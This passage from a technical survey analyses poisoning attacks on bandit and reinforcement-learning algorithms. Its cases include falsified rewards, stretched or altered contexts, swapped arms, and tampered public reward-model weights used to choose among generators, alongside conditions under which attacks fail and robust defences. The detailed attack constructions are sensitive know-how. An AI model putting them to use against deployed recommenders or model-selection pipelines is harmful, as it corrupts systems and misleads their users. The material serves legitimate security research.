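The replacement creates a linear problem that regret guarantees cover. The false rewards are those of an arm whose vector is zero, so they fit the model exactly, their mean never changes, and their noise is of the usual kind. Since each arm has its own vector, the attacker can set the other arms' vectors to zero without affecting the target's. The target arm's margin over the others is then its expected reward, which must stay above some fixed positive amount in every context. If there are several target arms, Garcelon and colleagues also assume that the best of them leads the others by a fixed amount in every context. The general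 argument then applies to any algorithm with sublinear regret.

For LinUCB with OFUL's type of confidence radius, they derive a more precise bound. If Δ is the margin, the number of rounds with a non-target arm is at most of order

$$\frac{K d^2(\log T)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

and the cost has the same order, because each replacement costs about as much as the reward it removes. The paper's abstract describes the cost as logarithmic, but this bound contains the square of the logarithm. It is also very loose at realistic horizons. With ten arms, 30 features and a million rounds, $Kd^2(\log T)^2$ is about 1.7 million even before dividing by Δ², which exceeds the number of rounds.

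The experiments show that the attack works much sooner than that. Garcelon and colleagues ran it for a million rounds on simulated problems of this size and on two collections of real ratings, Jester (jokes) and MovieLens (films), with a single target arm. They compared it with a contextual form of ACE, which subtracts only as much as necessary. In that variant, the attacker computes confidence ellipsoids from the genuine rewards and lowers the chosen arm's reward to just below a cautious estimate of the target's. LinUCB chose the target arm in the following shares of rounds:

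| | Simulated data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Rewards replaced by noise | 99.6% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Contextual ACE | 99.6% | 92.1% | 94.5% |

The lower shares on real ratings probably reflect the number of arms. The Jester problem has 40 jokes with 35 features each, and LinUCB has to learn separately that each joke is now worthless. For all the algorithms tested, the changes summed to less than about 8,000 on the simulated data, 50,000 on MovieLens and 120,000 on Jester. The attacker therefore changed a considerable part of the feedback on Jester, where a million rounds were too few for the share of false rewards to become negligible.

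Garcelon and colleagues also attacked EXP4, a contextual relative of EXP3 that chooses among the recommendations of several experts. Under attack, EXP4 chose the target in more than 93% of rounds on every data set. One of its experts always recommended the target, so the algorithm could learn to follow that expert. A guarantee for arbitrary rewards didn't prevent this, because the attacker changed the reward after the algorithm chose. EXP4 kept its regret low on the falsified rewards, which made the expert who recommended the target the best one to follow.

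The two attacks suit different circumstances. Replacing rewards with noise is backed by a proof, but it drops a non-target arm's reward to zero. This may pass unnoticed in advertising, where most impressions earn nothing, but would attract attention in other settings. Contextual ACE makes smaller changes. It sets the falsified reward a fixed percentage below the estimate for the target, so the margin doesn't shrink to zero. But the falsified rewards change over time as the ellipsoids contract, so no general regret guarantee applies, and Garcelon and colleagues expect this drift to make the attack easier to detect.

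The proof for the noise attack relies on bounded rewards. If rewards are unbounded, an attacker can still use contextual ACE against any algorithm. Garcelon and colleagues observed that the total change this attack makes to the rewards grows sublinearly in practice, but they have no proof. For LinUCB alone, they describe a third attack on unbounded rewards, which subtracts the full difference between the highest plausible reward of the chosen arm and the lowest plausible reward of the target. Its analysis uses the algorithm's index instead of the regret guarantee, and they report a total change of order log T.

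## When the geometry of the arms rules an attack out

In the shared-parameter model, unlike the separate-parameter one, OFUL also uses the target arm's rewards to estimate those of the other arms. Wang and colleagues prove that, as a result, an attacker cannot impose some targets with a sublinear amount of corruption, even on an algorithm with no special defences. Their attacker needs the algorithm to choose the target in nearly every round, whereas an attacker who poisons stored data wants a single choice from a fixed log.

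### What a cheap attacker cannot change

If an attack succeeds, the algorithm chooses the target in all but o(T) rounds, and the changes to the rewards total only o(T). The average change to the target's rewards therefore tends to zero, so OFUL's estimate of the target's expected reward ends up almost correct.

Let $\tilde x$ be the target arm's feature vector, $\theta_*$ the true parameter, and $\tilde\theta$ the false parameter that the attacker wants OFUL to learn. Both parameters must give the target the same expected reward, so $\langle\tilde x,\tilde\theta\rangle = \langle\tilde x,\theta_*\rangle$. The attacker can therefore change the parameter only in directions orthogonal to $\tilde x$, and the change must give every other arm a lower expected reward than the target under $\tilde\theta$.

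Suppose the target arm is (0.5, 0) and the true parameter is (0.4, 0.5), so the target's true reward is 0.2. The attacker can't change the parameter's first coordinate but can choose the second freely. If the only other arm is (0.8, 0.6), with a true reward of 0.62, a false second coordinate of −0.4 lowers that arm's apparent reward to 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08. The target then looks better by 0.12, so the attack works.

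Adding a third arm, (0.8, −0.6), rules the attack out. With a false second coordinate v, the two rivals appear to earn 0.32 + 0.6v and 0.32 − 0.6v. Their average is 0.32 whatever v is, so at least one of them always looks better than the target. The new arm has this effect even though it really earns 0.02, the least of the three, and OFUL would rarely choose it on clean data.

### The exact condition

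Wang and colleagues assume a fixed set of arms, and that neither the feature vectors nor the true parameter are longer than 1. Their test is a convex optimization problem, which can be written as

$$\max_{\varepsilon,\,\tilde\theta}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
\langle\tilde x,\tilde\theta\rangle \ge \varepsilon + \langle x_a,\tilde\theta\rangle & \text{for every rival } a,\\
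\langle\tilde x,\tilde\theta\rangle = \langle\tilde x,\theta_*\rangle,\\
\|\tilde\theta\|\le 1.
\end{cases}$$

The largest possible ε, called the attackability index ε\*, is the greatest lead the attacker can give the target arm without changing the target's expected reward. The limit on the length of $\tilde\theta$ keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. In the example, the index is 0.43 with one rival arm and −0.12 with two.

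The theorem is that a problem is attackable for a given target if and only if ε\* > 0. Attackable means that, for every algorithm with sublinear regret, some attack of sublinear cost succeeds with high probability at every sufficiently large horizon. The problem is unattackable if at least one algorithm with sublinear regret withstands all such attacks.

One direction follows from the regret argument behind most online attacks. If ε\* > 0, the attacker replaces each rival's reward with $\langle x_a,\tilde\theta\rangle$ plus noise and leaves the target's rewards alone. All the rewards then fit a single linear model in which the target is best by ε\*, so an algorithm with regret $R_T$ in that model chooses rivals at most $R_T/\varepsilon^*$ times. Suppose the only rival is (0.8, 0.6). If the second coordinate of $\tilde\theta$ is −0.4, the attacker subtracts 0.54 on average from the rival's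 reward and the target leads by 0.12, so the changes in expected reward add up to at most $4.5R_T$. At the most extreme permitted value, about −0.92, the attacker subtracts 0.85 and the target leads by 0.43, which lowers the limit to about $2R_T$.

For the other direction, Wang and colleagues show that LinUCB, in a version that is essentially OFUL, can withstand every cheap attack when ε\* ≤ 0. Suppose an attack did succeed:

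1. LinUCB has chosen the target in nearly all rounds, so true rewards dominate its estimate in the target's direction, and the error there tends to zero.
2. Whenever LinUCB chooses the target, the target's index is at least as high as every rival's.
3. The target's exploration bonus shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log T/T}$. If LinUCB has chosen the rivals m times in total, the bonus of a rival in any other direction is at least of order $\sqrt{\log T/m}$, which is larger because m is o(T).
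4. The target must therefore win on its estimated reward. LinUCB's own estimate would then supply a false parameter that gives the target a positive lead, which contradicts ε\* ≤ 0.

The third step is unusual because it needs a lower bound on an exploration bonus, while regret proofs need only upper bounds. Wang and colleagues also satisfy the length limit by choosing the ridge penalty λ so that the length of LinUCB's estimate stays below 1.

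The argument works when the index is negative but has a gap when it is exactly zero. The remaining error in the target's estimated reward can be as large as the attack cost divided by T, which may shrink more slowly than the difference between the bonuses. Suppose the true parameter in the three-arm example were (0, 0.5). The target's reward and the index would both be 0, so the theorem would classify the problem as unattackable. But an attacker could subtract $T^{-0.1}$ from each of the target's rewards, at a total cost of $T^{0.9}$, and feed the algorithm rewards that fit the parameter $(-2T^{-0.1}, 0)$. Both rivals would then earn $-1.6T^{-0.1}$, less than the target's $-T^{-0.1}$, and OFUL's regret guarantee would limit them to about $T^{0.6}$ rounds, so the attack would succeed at sublinear cost. An expected reward of exactly zero is rare, so this hardly affects the theorem's practical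 use.

### Which targets the geometry protects

Duality for linear inequalities gives a more visual form of the condition. If we ignore the length limit and assume the target's true expected reward is positive, the target is safe from attack exactly when some weighted average of the rivals lies on the line from the origin through the target, at the target or beyond it. In the example, the average of the two rivals is (0.8, 0), which points the same way as the target, (0.5, 0), and is longer. Whatever parameter the attacker chooses, that average earns 1.6 times as much as the target, and at least one rival must earn at least that much.

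If the target's expected reward is negative, being further out than the target is a disadvantage. With a true parameter of (−0.4, 0.5), the target would earn −0.2 and its rivals would average −0.32. Replacing the parameter's second coordinate with a false value of zero would therefore make the target appear best. Apart from the length limit, whether an arm can be attacked depends only on the feature vectors and the sign of that arm's expected reward.

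Arms without shared structure are attackable because no average of the rivals lies on the target's line. If the feature vectors are at right angles to one another, as in a bandit without contexts, the attacker can lower each rival's expected reward separately. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that such problems are attackable for any target, which agrees with the attacks on UCB. In their proof, they lower the rivals' expected rewards as far as necessary, without applying the length limit. This makes no difference if the target's expected reward is positive, because setting the rivals' expected rewards to zero is then enough.

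Scaling all feature vectors to the same length also removes the protection for any target with a positive expected reward. An average of different vectors of length 1 has length less than 1, so it can't reach the target or lie beyond it. A designer who normalises the features may therefore make a protected problem attackable without noticing.

Even when the geometry protects one target arm, the attacker may be able to impose another. In the three-arm example, the attacker can't impose (0.5, 0), whose expected reward is 0.2, but can impose (0.8, −0.6), whose expected reward is only 0.02. Under the false parameter (−0.284, −0.412), that arm's expected reward stays at 0.02, while the others fall to −0.14 and −0.47. A seller who wants exposure for a particular product may therefore fail, but an attacker who only wants to harm the site can still succeed.

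The protection also depends on the algorithm using the features. UCB without contexts would treat the three arms as unrelated, and the attack of Jun and colleagues would make it choose (0.5, 0) in nearly all rounds, with a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. An unattackable environment guarantees only that some algorithm with sublinear regret can resist attack, although Wang and colleagues describe attackability as a property of the environment.

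### Testing first and attacking afterwards

An attacker who doesn't know the true parameter can't compute the index. For this case, Wang and colleagues propose a two-stage attack that requires the attacker to know the horizon.

The attacker first looks for a parameter $\theta_0$ that would make the target the best arm, and gives up if there is none. For the first $T_1$ rounds, the attacker replaces all rewards, including the target's, with rewards generated from $\theta_0$. The algorithm soon chooses the target most of the time, and the attacker records the target's true rewards, which the algorithm doesn't see. Their average estimates the target's expected reward. This estimate and the feature vectors are the only inputs to the optimization problem. In the three-arm example, the search for $\theta_0$ succeeds because (−1, 0) gives the target an expected reward of −0.5 and both rivals −0.8.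 The attacker discovers only from the estimate that the target's true expected reward is positive and that the attack is hopeless.

If the estimated index is positive, the attacker spends the remaining rounds replacing the rivals' rewards according to the new false parameter. It leaves the target's rewards genuine, except that LinUCB's estimate still includes the false ones from the first stage, so the attacker corrects for all of them in a single reward the next time LinUCB chooses the target. This correction can be very large. With the single rival (0.8, 0.6), the best $\theta_0$ gives the target about −0.22 per trial instead of 0.2, so after 90 such trials the attacker has to report a reward of about 38. A system that learns from clicks could not receive such a reward, and a simple range check would catch it.

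A longer first stage (larger $T_1$) raises the attack cost and adds more false rewards for the rivals to LinUCB's data. A shorter one gives a worse estimate of the target's expected reward, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T_1}$, so the target's genuine rewards differ slightly from what the false parameter predicts in every later round. For LinUCB, the best balance is $T_1 = \sqrt T$. Both the attack cost and the number of rounds in which LinUCB picks a rival are then at most of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $\sqrt T$ if the attacker knows the true parameter. The bound also contains the factor d/ε\*. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, $dT^{3/4}$ already equals the horizon, so the theorem gives no useful limit at that scale.

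Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm designed to withstand falsified rewards, is harder to attack. Its guarantee allows extra regret proportional to the square of the corruption, so a first stage of $T_1$ false rewards can add about $T_1^2$ rounds in which it chooses rival arms. Wang and colleagues shorten the stage to $T^{2/5}$ rounds, which gives an attack cost of order $T^{4/5}$. The attack needs no large correction because the algorithm is already robust to the early false rewards. This result is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, which covers only corruption that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

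The main simulation used 30 arms of length 1, ten features, noise of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs. Wang and colleagues redrew each problem until it was attackable. Since the arms had equal lengths, the discarded problems must mostly have been ones where the target's expected reward was negative. LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination both chose the target in most rounds, whether or not the attacker knew the true parameter. The cost of the two-stage attack rose almost linearly during the first stage and much more slowly afterwards. Robust Phase Elimination chose the target less often than LinUCB, and the cost of attacking it was higher.

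In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how often the test wrongly rejects an attackable problem, using a three-arm problem with an index of only 0.005. (They print the third arm as (−2, 0), which would make the index negative, but (−1, 0) gives roughly the value they report.) With noise of 0.1, the test needed about ten rounds to answer correctly, and with noise of 0.3, errors almost disappeared after 50 rounds. The problem is easier than its index suggests because the target's expected reward is 0.5, and the test gives the right answer for any estimate of it between 0 and about 0.74.

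The two stages produce different reward distributions, so an algorithm that tests for sudden changes might detect the switch. Wang and colleagues doubt that the attacker can avoid this, because in some problems only a narrow range of false parameters works, and an attacker can hardly find it without first learning about the target. They leave open how to attack an algorithm with a change detector, how little an attacker can manipulate the rewards and still succeed, and whether one strategy works against every algorithm with sublinear regret when the attacker doesn't know the true parameter.

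### Decisions with later consequences

Unlike in a bandit problem, a choice in a Markov decision process (MDP) affects later rounds, because it influences which state the learner is in next. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector φ(s, a) of the state and the action. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy π†, which prescribes an action for every state.

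Their program looks for false reward parameters $\tilde\theta_h$, one for each step h:

$$\max\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}
Q_{\tilde\theta}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \varepsilon + Q_{\tilde\theta}(s,a) & \text{for all } a\ne\pi^\dagger(s),\\
\langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\tilde\theta_h\rangle = \langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta_h\rangle,\\
\|\tilde\theta_h\|\le\sqrt d,
\end{cases}$$

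for every step and every state that the target policy can reach at that step. Here Q is the expected total reward from taking an action now and following the target policy afterwards, computed with the false rewards. The theorem again states that the problem is attackable if and only if the maximum is positive. With H = 1 it reduces to the bandit condition.

The attacker now has to preserve the true rewards of the target actions in every state the policy visits, not just the rewards of one arm. Each additional linearly independent feature vector among these actions reduces the attacker's freedom. If the vectors span all d dimensions at some step, the false parameter for that step must equal the true one. Protection can also arise when actions share no features. A wrong action may lead to a state where the target policy earns a high reward. The attacker must leave that reward unchanged, and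 a false penalty of limited size may not outweigh it. The program gives an index of −0.1 for a known two-step example of a target that no attacker can impose with little tampering.

The proof for a negative index uses LSVI-UCB, a counterpart of LinUCB for linear MDPs. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues let its ridge penalty grow in proportion to √t to keep the norms of the estimates small, and prove that the algorithm's regret remains sublinear. For an index of exactly zero, they consider only false rewards of the form the program allows, so the borderline case remains doubtful here too. They also give a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know the MDP. It needs corruption of order $T^{3/4}$ under a long list of conditions, including that the first stage succeeds. If the attack's own tests fail, a different attack might still work.

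The experiments covered three simulated control tasks, including Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot. These tasks aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a model to find features that made them approximately linear, then applied the test to the result. For each task, they collected 100 cases that the test classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as protected. The attacker's policy prevailed in 97% to 100% of the attackable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the protected ones. Different training runs produced different features for the same task, and the test's result changed with them. The test classified Half-Cheetah as attackable with some sets of features and protected with others.

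## Tampering with contexts, actions or the reward model

An attacker who can't edit the rewards can falsify the context or the chosen arm. In a news recommender, for example, the algorithm would then attribute a genuine reward to the wrong reader or article. If a separate model computes the rewards, an attacker can also alter that model before the algorithm starts.

### Stretched contexts

Garcelon and colleagues mislead LinUCB in the separate-parameter model by changing only the length of the contexts. The attacker sees each context x before LinUCB does and works out which arm LinUCB would choose. Unless it is a target arm, the attacker multiplies x by a factor m > 1. LinUCB still chooses the same arm, because this multiplies every arm's index by the same factor. LinUCB then stores the user's genuine reward with the context mx.

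Ridge regression on such records gives an estimate close to $\theta_a/m$, so arm a appears to earn only 1/m of its true reward in every genuine context. The attacker needs to know a reward ν > 0 that at least one target arm reaches in every context, and sets m = 2/ν. Expected rewards are at most 1, so the other arms appear to earn at most ν/2 and a target arm always looks better. The target arms' records remain accurate.

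Stretching also shrinks the exploration bonus, because a record with the context mx adds $m^2xx^\top$ to the matrix $V_a$. Suppose there is one feature, λ = 1, every true context is 1, and an arm's true coefficient is 0.8. Ten genuine records give an estimate of 0.73 and an uncertainty of 0.30. If the attacker stretches those contexts by m = 4, the estimate falls to 0.20 and the uncertainty to 0.08, the same uncertainty as after 160 genuine trials. LinUCB therefore soon stops choosing the arm.

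Under this attack, LinUCB chooses non-target arms in at most order $K^2d^3(\log T)^3$ rounds, and the total change to the contexts is at most 2/ν times the bound on those rounds. The proof assumes that the attacker can predict every choice and that genuine contexts are no longer than νL/2, where L is the greatest length LinUCB allows for. Garcelon and colleagues argue that an advertiser could learn ν from earlier campaigns. The length condition is harder to meet. If the target has a click rate of 5%, the attacker stretches contexts by a factor of 40, so genuine contexts can be at most L/40 long. The attacker can stretch longer contexts only up to L, and the proof no longer applies.

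Their experiments didn't impose the condition on length. They made 30% of the arms targets, gave the attacker the exact value of ν, and averaged 20 runs of a million rounds. The algorithms chose a target arm in the following shares of rounds:

| | Simulated data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 28.9% | 26.6% | 31.1% |
| LinUCB, attacked | 98.6% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| ε-greedy, attacked | 89.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
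| Linear Thompson sampling, attacked | 30.9% | 97.3% | 98.8% |

Linear Thompson sampling chooses arms partly at random, so the attacker can mispredict its choice. If the attacker stretches a context because it expects a non-target arm, but the algorithm chooses a target arm, the algorithm stores the stretched context in the target arm's record. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that this is why the attack failed on the simulated data.

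The attack changes only the length of the contexts, so a system that rescales every context to the same length before using it would undo the attack. In the shared-parameter model, however, rescaling the arms' feature vectors can remove the protection that their geometry gives against false rewards.

### A single infected user

An attacker who has infected one user's computer controls only that user's context, $x^\dagger$. Garcelon and colleagues ask when such an attacker can make LinUCB choose a target arm for the user. They look for the smallest change $y$ such that, in the context $x^\dagger + y$, the target's index exceeds every other arm's by a fixed margin.

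An arm's index is the highest reward that any vector in its confidence ellipsoid predicts, so the attack is possible exactly when the target's ellipsoid contains a vector that is not a weighted average of vectors from the rivals' ellipsoids. If there is no such vector, at least one rival has an index as high as the target's in every context. If there is one, a plane separates it from the set of averages, and the target has the highest index in a context that points at right angles to the plane, toward the vector's side. The attacker can then lengthen this context until the target's index exceeds every rival's by the required margin.

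When the condition fails, LinUCB won't choose the target for any user, infected or not. A target that LinUCB has rarely tried usually meets the condition because its confidence ellipsoid is still large.

Finding the smallest change is a non-convex problem. Garcelon and colleagues also offer a convex version, which replaces the target's ellipsoid with its centre and so imposes a stricter constraint than necessary. They tested both versions with 100 equally frequent contexts, one of them infected, and chose the worst arm for that context as the target. With the exact version, LinUCB chose the target for the infected user 88.3% of the time on the simulated data and more than 99.9% on Jester and MovieLens, compared with less than 0.4% without an attack. With the convex version, the rates were 13.8% on the simulated data, 97.8% on Jester and 4.1% on MovieLens.

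Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good result on Jester to its geometry. Only 5% of its arms have true vectors inside the convex hull of the other arms' vectors, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the simulated data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the convex attack did worse on MovieLens than on the simulated data.

The total change to the contexts grew in proportion to the horizon. The attacker has to alter the infected user's context at nearly every visit. The false records don't make later visits easier to attack, because they pair the false context with a poor reward for the target arm, which tends to lower the target's index there.

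### Swapped arms

*Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) analyses action poisoning in the separate-parameter model. In these attacks, the attacker swaps the chosen arm for another. Liu and Lai measure attack cost as the number of rounds with a swap.

The attacker can only draw rewards from real arms, so no swap can make a rival look worse than the worst arm. The target therefore has to be better than the worst arm in every context. Liu and Lai assume that expected rewards are positive and that, for some α between 0 and 0.5, the worst arm earns at most 1 − 2α times as much as the target. If these assumptions fail, the number of swaps may have to grow in proportion to T.

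In the white-box version, the attacker knows every arm's vector. When LinUCB chooses the target, the attacker does nothing. When LinUCB chooses another arm, the attacker carries out the target with probability q and the worst arm for the current context with probability 1 − q, where q satisfies

$$q\,\langle x,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle + (1-q)\min_i\langle x,\theta_i\rangle = (1-\alpha)\,\langle x,\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle .$$

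If the target arm has a mean reward of 0.5, the worst arm has a mean reward of 0.2 and α = 0.2, the attacker needs an average reward of 0.4, so it plays the target arm in two thirds of these rounds.

The mixture makes every non-target arm appear to have the vector $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{target}}$. The rewards then fit a linear model in which the target is best, so the regret argument for reward attacks applies to any algorithm with sublinear regret. Always carrying out the worst arm would be simpler, but the worst arm can change with the context, so the rewards might not fit a linear model.

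For LinUCB with OFUL's type of radius, the number of swaps is at most of order

$$\frac{Kd^2(\log T)^2}{(\alpha\gamma)^2},$$

where γ is the target's lowest expected reward in any context. The exact bound is loose. With the settings of Liu and Lai's own simulation, it exceeds the million rounds unless αγ is above 0.43, even though α can't reach 0.5.

The black-box attacker knows only α, or a lower limit for it, and has to estimate the vectors while attacking. To find the worst arm, the attacker picks the non-target arm with the lowest lower confidence bound. To correct for its own random choices, it weights each observed reward by one over the probability of the swap that produced it, so a reward from an arm picked with probability one third counts three times. The estimates determine q, which the attacker keeps between 0.5 and 1 − α. The theorem for LinUCB bounds the number of swaps at order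 $(\log T)^3$, which is one more logarithmic factor than in the white-box version. The bound also has larger factors of d, K and 1/α.

Liu and Lai tested both versions with ten arms, six features and a million rounds. LinUCB chose the target in the following shares of rounds:

| | Simulated data | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| White-box | 98.1% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
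| Black-box | 91.6% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

The attacker intervenes only when LinUCB chooses an arm other than the target, so the black-box attack needed at most about 84,000 swaps on the simulated data and 125,000 on Jester. In those rounds, users got either the target or the presumed worst arm, whatever LinUCB had chosen.

### AdvBandit and neural bandits

Neural bandits replace the linear reward model with a neural network. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) proposes AdvBandit, a context attack on these algorithms. The attacker sees the true contexts and the victim's choices but not the rewards or the victim's parameters. In each attacked round, the attacker tries to make the victim choose the arm that looks worst, rather than a fixed target arm.

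The attack has four parts:

1. The attacker trains a network to imitate the victim's recent choices, with one output for an arm's estimated reward and another for its uncertainty. It repeats the training every 100 rounds because the victim keeps learning.
2. It scores each round by the likely success of an attack, the likely harm and the risk of detection, and attacks only when the lowest of these scores is high compared with earlier rounds.
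3. A second bandit algorithm, run by the attacker, sets three weights that balance effectiveness against two kinds of inconspicuousness: resemblance to normal contexts and smoothness from one attack to the next.
4. The attacker uses the imitation network to calculate a change of at most 0.3 to each feature.

Telikani and Gandomi ran the attack for 5,000 rounds and altered the contexts in about 200 of them. The data came from Yelp (restaurant ratings), MovieLens and Disin, a collection of real and fake news articles. In each round, the victim had to find the one badly rated or fake item among ten. They report the following success rates on Yelp, where success means that the altered context flipped the victim's choice:

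| Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS (Thompson sampling) | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | 58.2% |
| R-NeuralUCB | 53.4% |

RobustBandit and R-NeuralUCB are designed to withstand corruption. RobustBandit, which was run as a linear UCB algorithm with an added defence, is the only victim without a neural network. None of the victims is OFUL, so the figures don't measure how vulnerable OFUL is.

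The paper's results are also inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives success rates of 42% for R-NeuralUCB on Yelp, 41% for RobustBandit and 57.8% for NeuralUCB. For the standard attack on R-NeuralUCB on Yelp, different tables list the victim's regret as 673, 573 and 393. The robust algorithms resist better than NeuralUCB in both sets of success rates, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The main theorem is also doubtful. It gives a lower bound on the victim's regret that grows with the number of attacks and depends on the margin $\Delta - 2L_h\epsilon$, where Δ is the best arm's lead over the target, ε is the largest change allowed to a feature, and $L_h$ limits how fast rewards vary with the context. Changing the contexts of both arms can shift the difference between their rewards by at most $2L_h\epsilon$, so a positive margin means the attacker can't deceive a victim who has learned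 the rewards correctly. Telikani and Gandomi instead interpret a positive margin as a sign that the attacker can close the gap.

### A reward model with altered weights

Developers increasingly use bandit algorithms to find the best of several image generators or language models. Each generator is an arm, and a reward model scores the image it produces when chosen. Many reward models are publicly available on sites such as Hugging Face. In the attack that Hosseini and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, the developer downloads a reward model whose weights the attacker has slightly changed.

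The main victim is UCB without contexts, running on a stored log of images. The reward of an image with feature vector X is $w^\top X$, and the attacker replaces w with w + δ. The attacker knows the log and the order in which each generator's images appear, and can therefore simulate the whole run in advance. For UCB to choose generator i over j in round t, the altered weights must satisfy

$$(w+\delta)^\top(\bar X_i-\bar X_j) > \sqrt{2\log t}\left(\frac1{\sqrt{N_j}}-\frac1{\sqrt{N_i}}\right),$$

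where $\bar X_i$ is the average feature vector of the $N_i$ images UCB has seen from generator i. These constraints are linear in δ, so the smallest successful change is again the solution of a quadratic program.

An attacker who wants to dictate every choice needs (T − K)(K − 1) constraints, but one who only wants to stop UCB from choosing the best generator needs far fewer. This attacker simulates the run and adds a constraint only when UCB would otherwise choose that generator. In experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the number of constraints added this way grew roughly like log T.

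The change needed shrinks with the number of features d because each image's features contain random variation in d directions. Suppose each feature has variance 1 and the generators' expected feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If UCB has seen N images from each of two generators, the difference between their averages has a squared length of about 2 + 2d/N. To shift the difference in average reward by 1, the attacker needs a δ of length

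$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2+2d/N}} .$$

For N = 10, the length is 0.070 with 1,000 features and 0.0071 with 100,000, so it falls roughly as $d^{-1/2}$. A change this small hardly affects the expected score of a generator's new images. The change works by exploiting accidental features of the images in the log.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that an attacker can dictate every choice if d exceeds (T − K)(K − 1), with a change of length at most of order

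$$\sqrt{\frac{T^3\log T\,\log d}{Kd}} .$$

The proof assumes independent features of variance 1. The bound grows quickly with T, partly because successive averages share most of their images, which makes them hard to control separately. With three generators and 100 rounds, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below the length of w only once there are about 26 million features. The evidence for smaller problems comes from the experiments.

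On simulated data, the attacks always succeeded against UCB, ε-greedy and an algorithm that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one arm. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect, however large. Hosseini and colleagues also ran a test with real images, using five generators, 30 prompts and 100 images per prompt from each generator. They altered a small part of two public reward models, one for aesthetic quality and one for how well an image matches its prompt. For about 80% of the prompts, the success rate was between 90% and 100%.

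They also attacked two algorithms designed for corrupted rewards, with 1,000 features and up to 1,000 rounds. Fast–Slow, by Lykouris and colleagues, failed every time when the reward model's weights were changed by a vector of length about 0.3. A version of UCB that discards extreme rewards failed every time against a change of about 0.2. These results don't refute the algorithms' guarantees, because the attacks caused more corruption than the algorithms were set up to handle. If the features have variance 1, a change of length 0.3 alters a typical reward by about 0.24, or about 240 in total over 1,000 rounds, but Fast–Slow's corruption parameter was 0.5. The other algorithm was set up for 15% false rewards, but changing the weights falsifies nearly all of them.

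Shuffling the first half of the log before the run sharply reduced the attack's success rate, and shuffling three quarters worked better than shuffling one quarter. The attacker calculates δ for the running averages that a particular order of the log produces, and shuffling changes those averages. Shuffling protects less against an attacker who can make the wrong generator look best on the whole log.

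### What the corruption level covers

The corruption level C measures changes to rewards, and swapped arms can be treated as such changes. If the algorithm chooses arm a and the attacker carries out arm b, the swap has the same effect on the expected reward as adding $\langle x,\theta_b-\theta_a\rangle$. With expected rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most the number of swaps. A defence's guarantee then applies, provided that it covers a strong adversary, because the attacker acts after the algorithm chooses.

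A false context $\tilde x$ can also be expressed as a false reward, since the algorithm receives

$$\langle x,\theta_a\rangle+\eta = \langle\tilde x,\theta_a\rangle+\langle x-\tilde x,\theta_a\rangle+\eta .$$

If no arm's vector is longer than $S$, the middle term is at most $S\|x-\tilde x\|$. A defence can therefore limit the damage to the estimates, as long as the false contexts stay within the permitted length. But its guarantee covers regret calculated from the contexts the algorithm sees, while users respond according to their true contexts. Using the true contexts instead adds at most $2S\|x-\tilde x\|$ to the regret of each attacked round.

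This extra term does no harm when contexts are stretched, because the best arm for mx is also the best arm for x. But it can account for the infected user's entire loss. Even an algorithm given every arm's exact vector would choose the best arm for the false context, which could be the worst arm for her true context.

A change δ to the reward model's weights counts towards C through the rewards it alters, so a small δ doesn't imply a small C. In the example with ten images from each of two generators, shifting the difference in average reward by 1 requires changing individual rewards by a total of at least 10. Increasing the number of features from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the length of δ by a factor of ten but leaves this minimum for C unchanged.

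## Defences that eliminate arms in phases

A wider confidence ellipsoid restores OFUL's guarantee under attack, but the corruption level C then multiplies √T. Work on robust bandit algorithms aims for a bound in which C appears in a separate term:

$$\text{regret} \le \text{clean regret} + (\text{a modest factor})\times C .$$

If an attacker flips 300 clicks, the site should lose at most a small multiple of 300 clicks, however long the algorithm runs. No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C, where C is the total corruption, so no guarantee can be much better than this.

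Against a weak adversary, EXP3 already tolerates corruption in bandits without contexts, with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ plus at most 2C, where C is the amount of corruption. But its regret without an attack can be much higher than UCB's. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a billion rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is 100,000, while UCB's regret is about 1,900, ignoring constants. The aim is therefore to tolerate corruption and still have regret that grows only with log T when nobody attacks, preferably without knowing C in advance.

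### Layers that run at different speeds

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) starts from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. This algorithm tries the remaining arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval for each. It permanently drops an arm when that arm's interval lies entirely below another's. An attacker who falsifies about log T early rewards can make the algorithm drop the best arm.

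If C is known, a simple repair works. The attacker can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the algorithm widens each interval to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}$$

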